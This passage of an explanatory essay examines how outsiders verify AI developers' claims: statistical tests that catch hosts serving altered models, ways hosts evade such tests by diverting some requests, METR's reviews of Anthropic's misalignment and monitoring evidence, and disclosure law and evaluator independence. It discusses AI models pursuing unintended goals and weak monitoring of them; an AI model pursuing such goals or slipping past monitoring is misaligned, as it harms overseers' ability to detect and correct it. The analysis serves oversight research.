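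Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit," and a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The official weights produce "apple" three times and "pear" once, while the host's model produces "apple" once and "pear" three times. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so the average score is 0.5. Between the sets, six of the 16 pairs match, so the average is 0.375. The difference is 0.5 + 0.5 − (2 × 0.375), or 0.25.

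To judge whether 0.25 is large, the tester randomly splits all eight answers into two groups of four and recalculates the difference. The difference is at least 0.25 in 34 of the 70 possible splits, so four answers from each side are no evidence against the host. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, fewer than one random split in 10,000 would produce a difference as large, and the tester could be confident that the models were not the same.

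Gao and colleagues first tried the test on copies they had altered themselves, for example by compressing them. With an average of ten answers per prompt, they detected the median alteration 77.4 percent of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. If the test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, chance would explain one or two of the 11. The other differences are probably real, but they don't prove cheating, since a host may compress a model openly or have a software bug.

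A host that knows about such tests can make itself harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text worked poorly when a host compressed the model slightly or sent only some requests to a cheaper one. If the host diverts one request in ten, the difference in the formula above shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues got better results from the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, but many hosts don't release these. Secure hardware could prove which software a machine is running, if the host agreed to use it.

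Outsiders have no official weights to compare with for closed models, but they can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't. It identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. In tests of three of the services, nearly half of the identity checks failed, so some of those papers may describe a model their authors never used.

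This method can't catch a developer that changes the model behind its own service, because that service is the standard of comparison. A tester could compare this month's answers with last month's, but she would learn only that something had changed, and might raise a false alarm over an announced feature, such as Anthropic's practice of passing blocked requests to a less capable model. Developers of open-weight models are better placed to check hosts regularly. In 2025 Moonshot published a tool that compares other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model with its own.

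### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

Outsiders can't test some claims by prompting a model. For example, they need to see a company's internal evidence to judge whether the company would notice its own AI agents misbehaving. The non-profit METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In October 2026, three METR reviewers assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less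 credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

On one important point, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have formed too favourable an impression even if every sentence was true. Comparing documents for consistency wouldn't have helped, because the problem was what the public version omitted.

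An earlier review by METR (2026) found an error in Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could automate research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A company can thus reach the right conclusion about one model through a poor argument, and the same kind of argument may lead to a wrong conclusion about the next.

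METR returned to the subject in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's staff had much wider access for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges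 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

Other reviews involved less secrecy or produced milder criticism. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the four companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted copy, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

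### Reports on social effects

Outsiders can learn a great deal about a model's answers without the company's help. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer reports released alongside new models with 183 later sources, most of them from third parties. It looked for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators.

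Each subject received a 0 if the report omitted it, a 1 for a vague statement such as "We check for X", a 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62.

Part of the gap arises because a developer gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, whereas an outside paper on bias exists only because someone measured bias. The results for individual developers are somewhat fairer to compare, because they also count a zero for any subject that no outsider covered. Third parties still averaged 2.10 on OpenAI's models, against 0.74 for OpenAI's own reports.

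AI21 Labs came third in the Stanford index but averaged 0.29 in the study, tied for the lowest of the 16 developers in its main comparison. The two results are compatible because a developer can earn many of the index's points by describing its data suppliers or usage rules, without measuring whether its model treats people fairly.

Developers also now report less on some subjects than they used to. Meta scored 3 for its reporting on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only 1 for Llama 3 and Llama 4. Across all developers, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although Meta still scored 3 on that subject for Llama 4. In interviews, one industry employee blamed the lack of reporting on companies that "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said developers often ran such evaluations only if the results helped to sell the product, affected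 business figures or met a legal requirement. The interviews were anonymous, and Reuel and colleagues don't present them as representative.

Third parties can't fill every gap. Only about 12 percent of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it. A researcher can test a chatbot for stereotypes by questioning it, but its answers won't show how much the people who labelled its training data were paid.

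### Late documents and a complaint in California

A missing document is the easiest breach to prove, since a critic needs only the model's release date. In 2025, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Those delays broke no American disclosure law at the time, but since January 2026 a frontier developer that publishes late can breach California's SB 53.

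SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but violations of this rule are much harder to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it launched its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had launched it without them.

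OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework called for these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to act on its own over long periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general declined to comment on any investigation.

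The outcome depends more on what OpenAI's framework meant than on what OpenAI did, and OpenAI wrote the framework. Vague promises are harder for critics to check than precise ones and let a company defend almost any release, so the law may favor companies that write vague frameworks unless officials insist on clearer ones.

### Who chooses the reviewers, and who pays them

Anthropic widened METR's access in October 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have expertise and independence, hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. It has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, responded that expertise and repeatable tests mattered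 as well as access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about working as an evaluator.

*Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (Syzov, 2026) sets out the terms of that access. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The October review of misalignment was done under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication or cut any passage, though it made no cuts.

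Critics don't think these terms make METR independent. SE Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR takes no cash from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees and is far smaller than Anthropic, which could end the arrangement at any time.

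The objections about staffing and revocable access are strong, and wider access doesn't answer them. METR has repeatedly published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, so the suggestion that it is too friendly to criticise the company is less convincing. But a reviewer can criticise a company publicly and still have no power to change anything. SE Gyges contrasts METR with bank supervisors, who have state authority.

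Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has been Anthropic's commercial partner since December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own test of financial independence. The companies that signed the White House accord will likewise choose their own auditors by the end of December. By contrast, the US Government Accountability Office, which found errors in federal AI inventories, works for Congress, so the agencies it audits can't replace it with a more lenient auditor.

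Researchers who compile indices can have conflicts of interest too. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the 2025 Stanford index, took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues state that the team had already finalised the scores, that Klyman took no further part and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. They disclosed the conflict fully, but readers who trust Google's score of 41 are still relying on that account.

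In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try the same safety methods, scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators did careful work. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to accept their judgement on difficult questions.

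Six weeks later, Anthropic's redactions in the November assessment showed how much this plan depends on the company. Anthropic had removed information that it said could speed up other AI developers, so outsiders couldn't check much of METR's reasoning. A government inspector with full access would face the same problem when writing for the public, but she could act on what she had seen.

### Protection for people who report problems

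Employees can reveal things that a company keeps from its reviewers. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees, such as an accountant who noticed that a transparency report understated the computing bill, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

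Outside researchers are more exposed, because trying to provoke dangerous answers may violate the developer's terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and others, proposed that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith. Reuel and colleagues also list such safe harbours among the reforms that could improve reporting. A company's promise is weaker than a legal right, but it would remove a reason for researchers to avoid the most awkward questions.

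### Whether penalties for false statements are enough

Lawmakers could let companies report on themselves and punish those that lie. This is cheap, and it spares honest companies the cost of an audit. A company that lies would also risk being reported by any employee who knows the truth. The EU can already fine a developer that supplies incorrect information to the Commission, and California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

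California's penalty is too small to deter false disclosures by itself. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer that thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught would face an expected fine of at most $100,000, or 0.02 percent of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large. Bad publicity would probably cost it more, but only if someone discovered the falsehood.

Most of the problems reviewers have found were not false statements. Anthropic's survey was weak evidence, and its public risk report left out examples that made its monitoring look worse. Many of the developers in the social-impact study disclosed so little that they made few claims that could be false. The clearest falsehood was a missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as negative. That may well have been an honest mistake, and SB 53 exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in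 good faith.

Penalties should work better for facts that a second party also records. If a developer understated how much computing power it used for training to stay below a legal threshold, the cloud company that rented it the processors would have a bill showing the hours. Officials would need the power to ask for that bill. Google and Meta train on their own machines, so no such bill exists for them.
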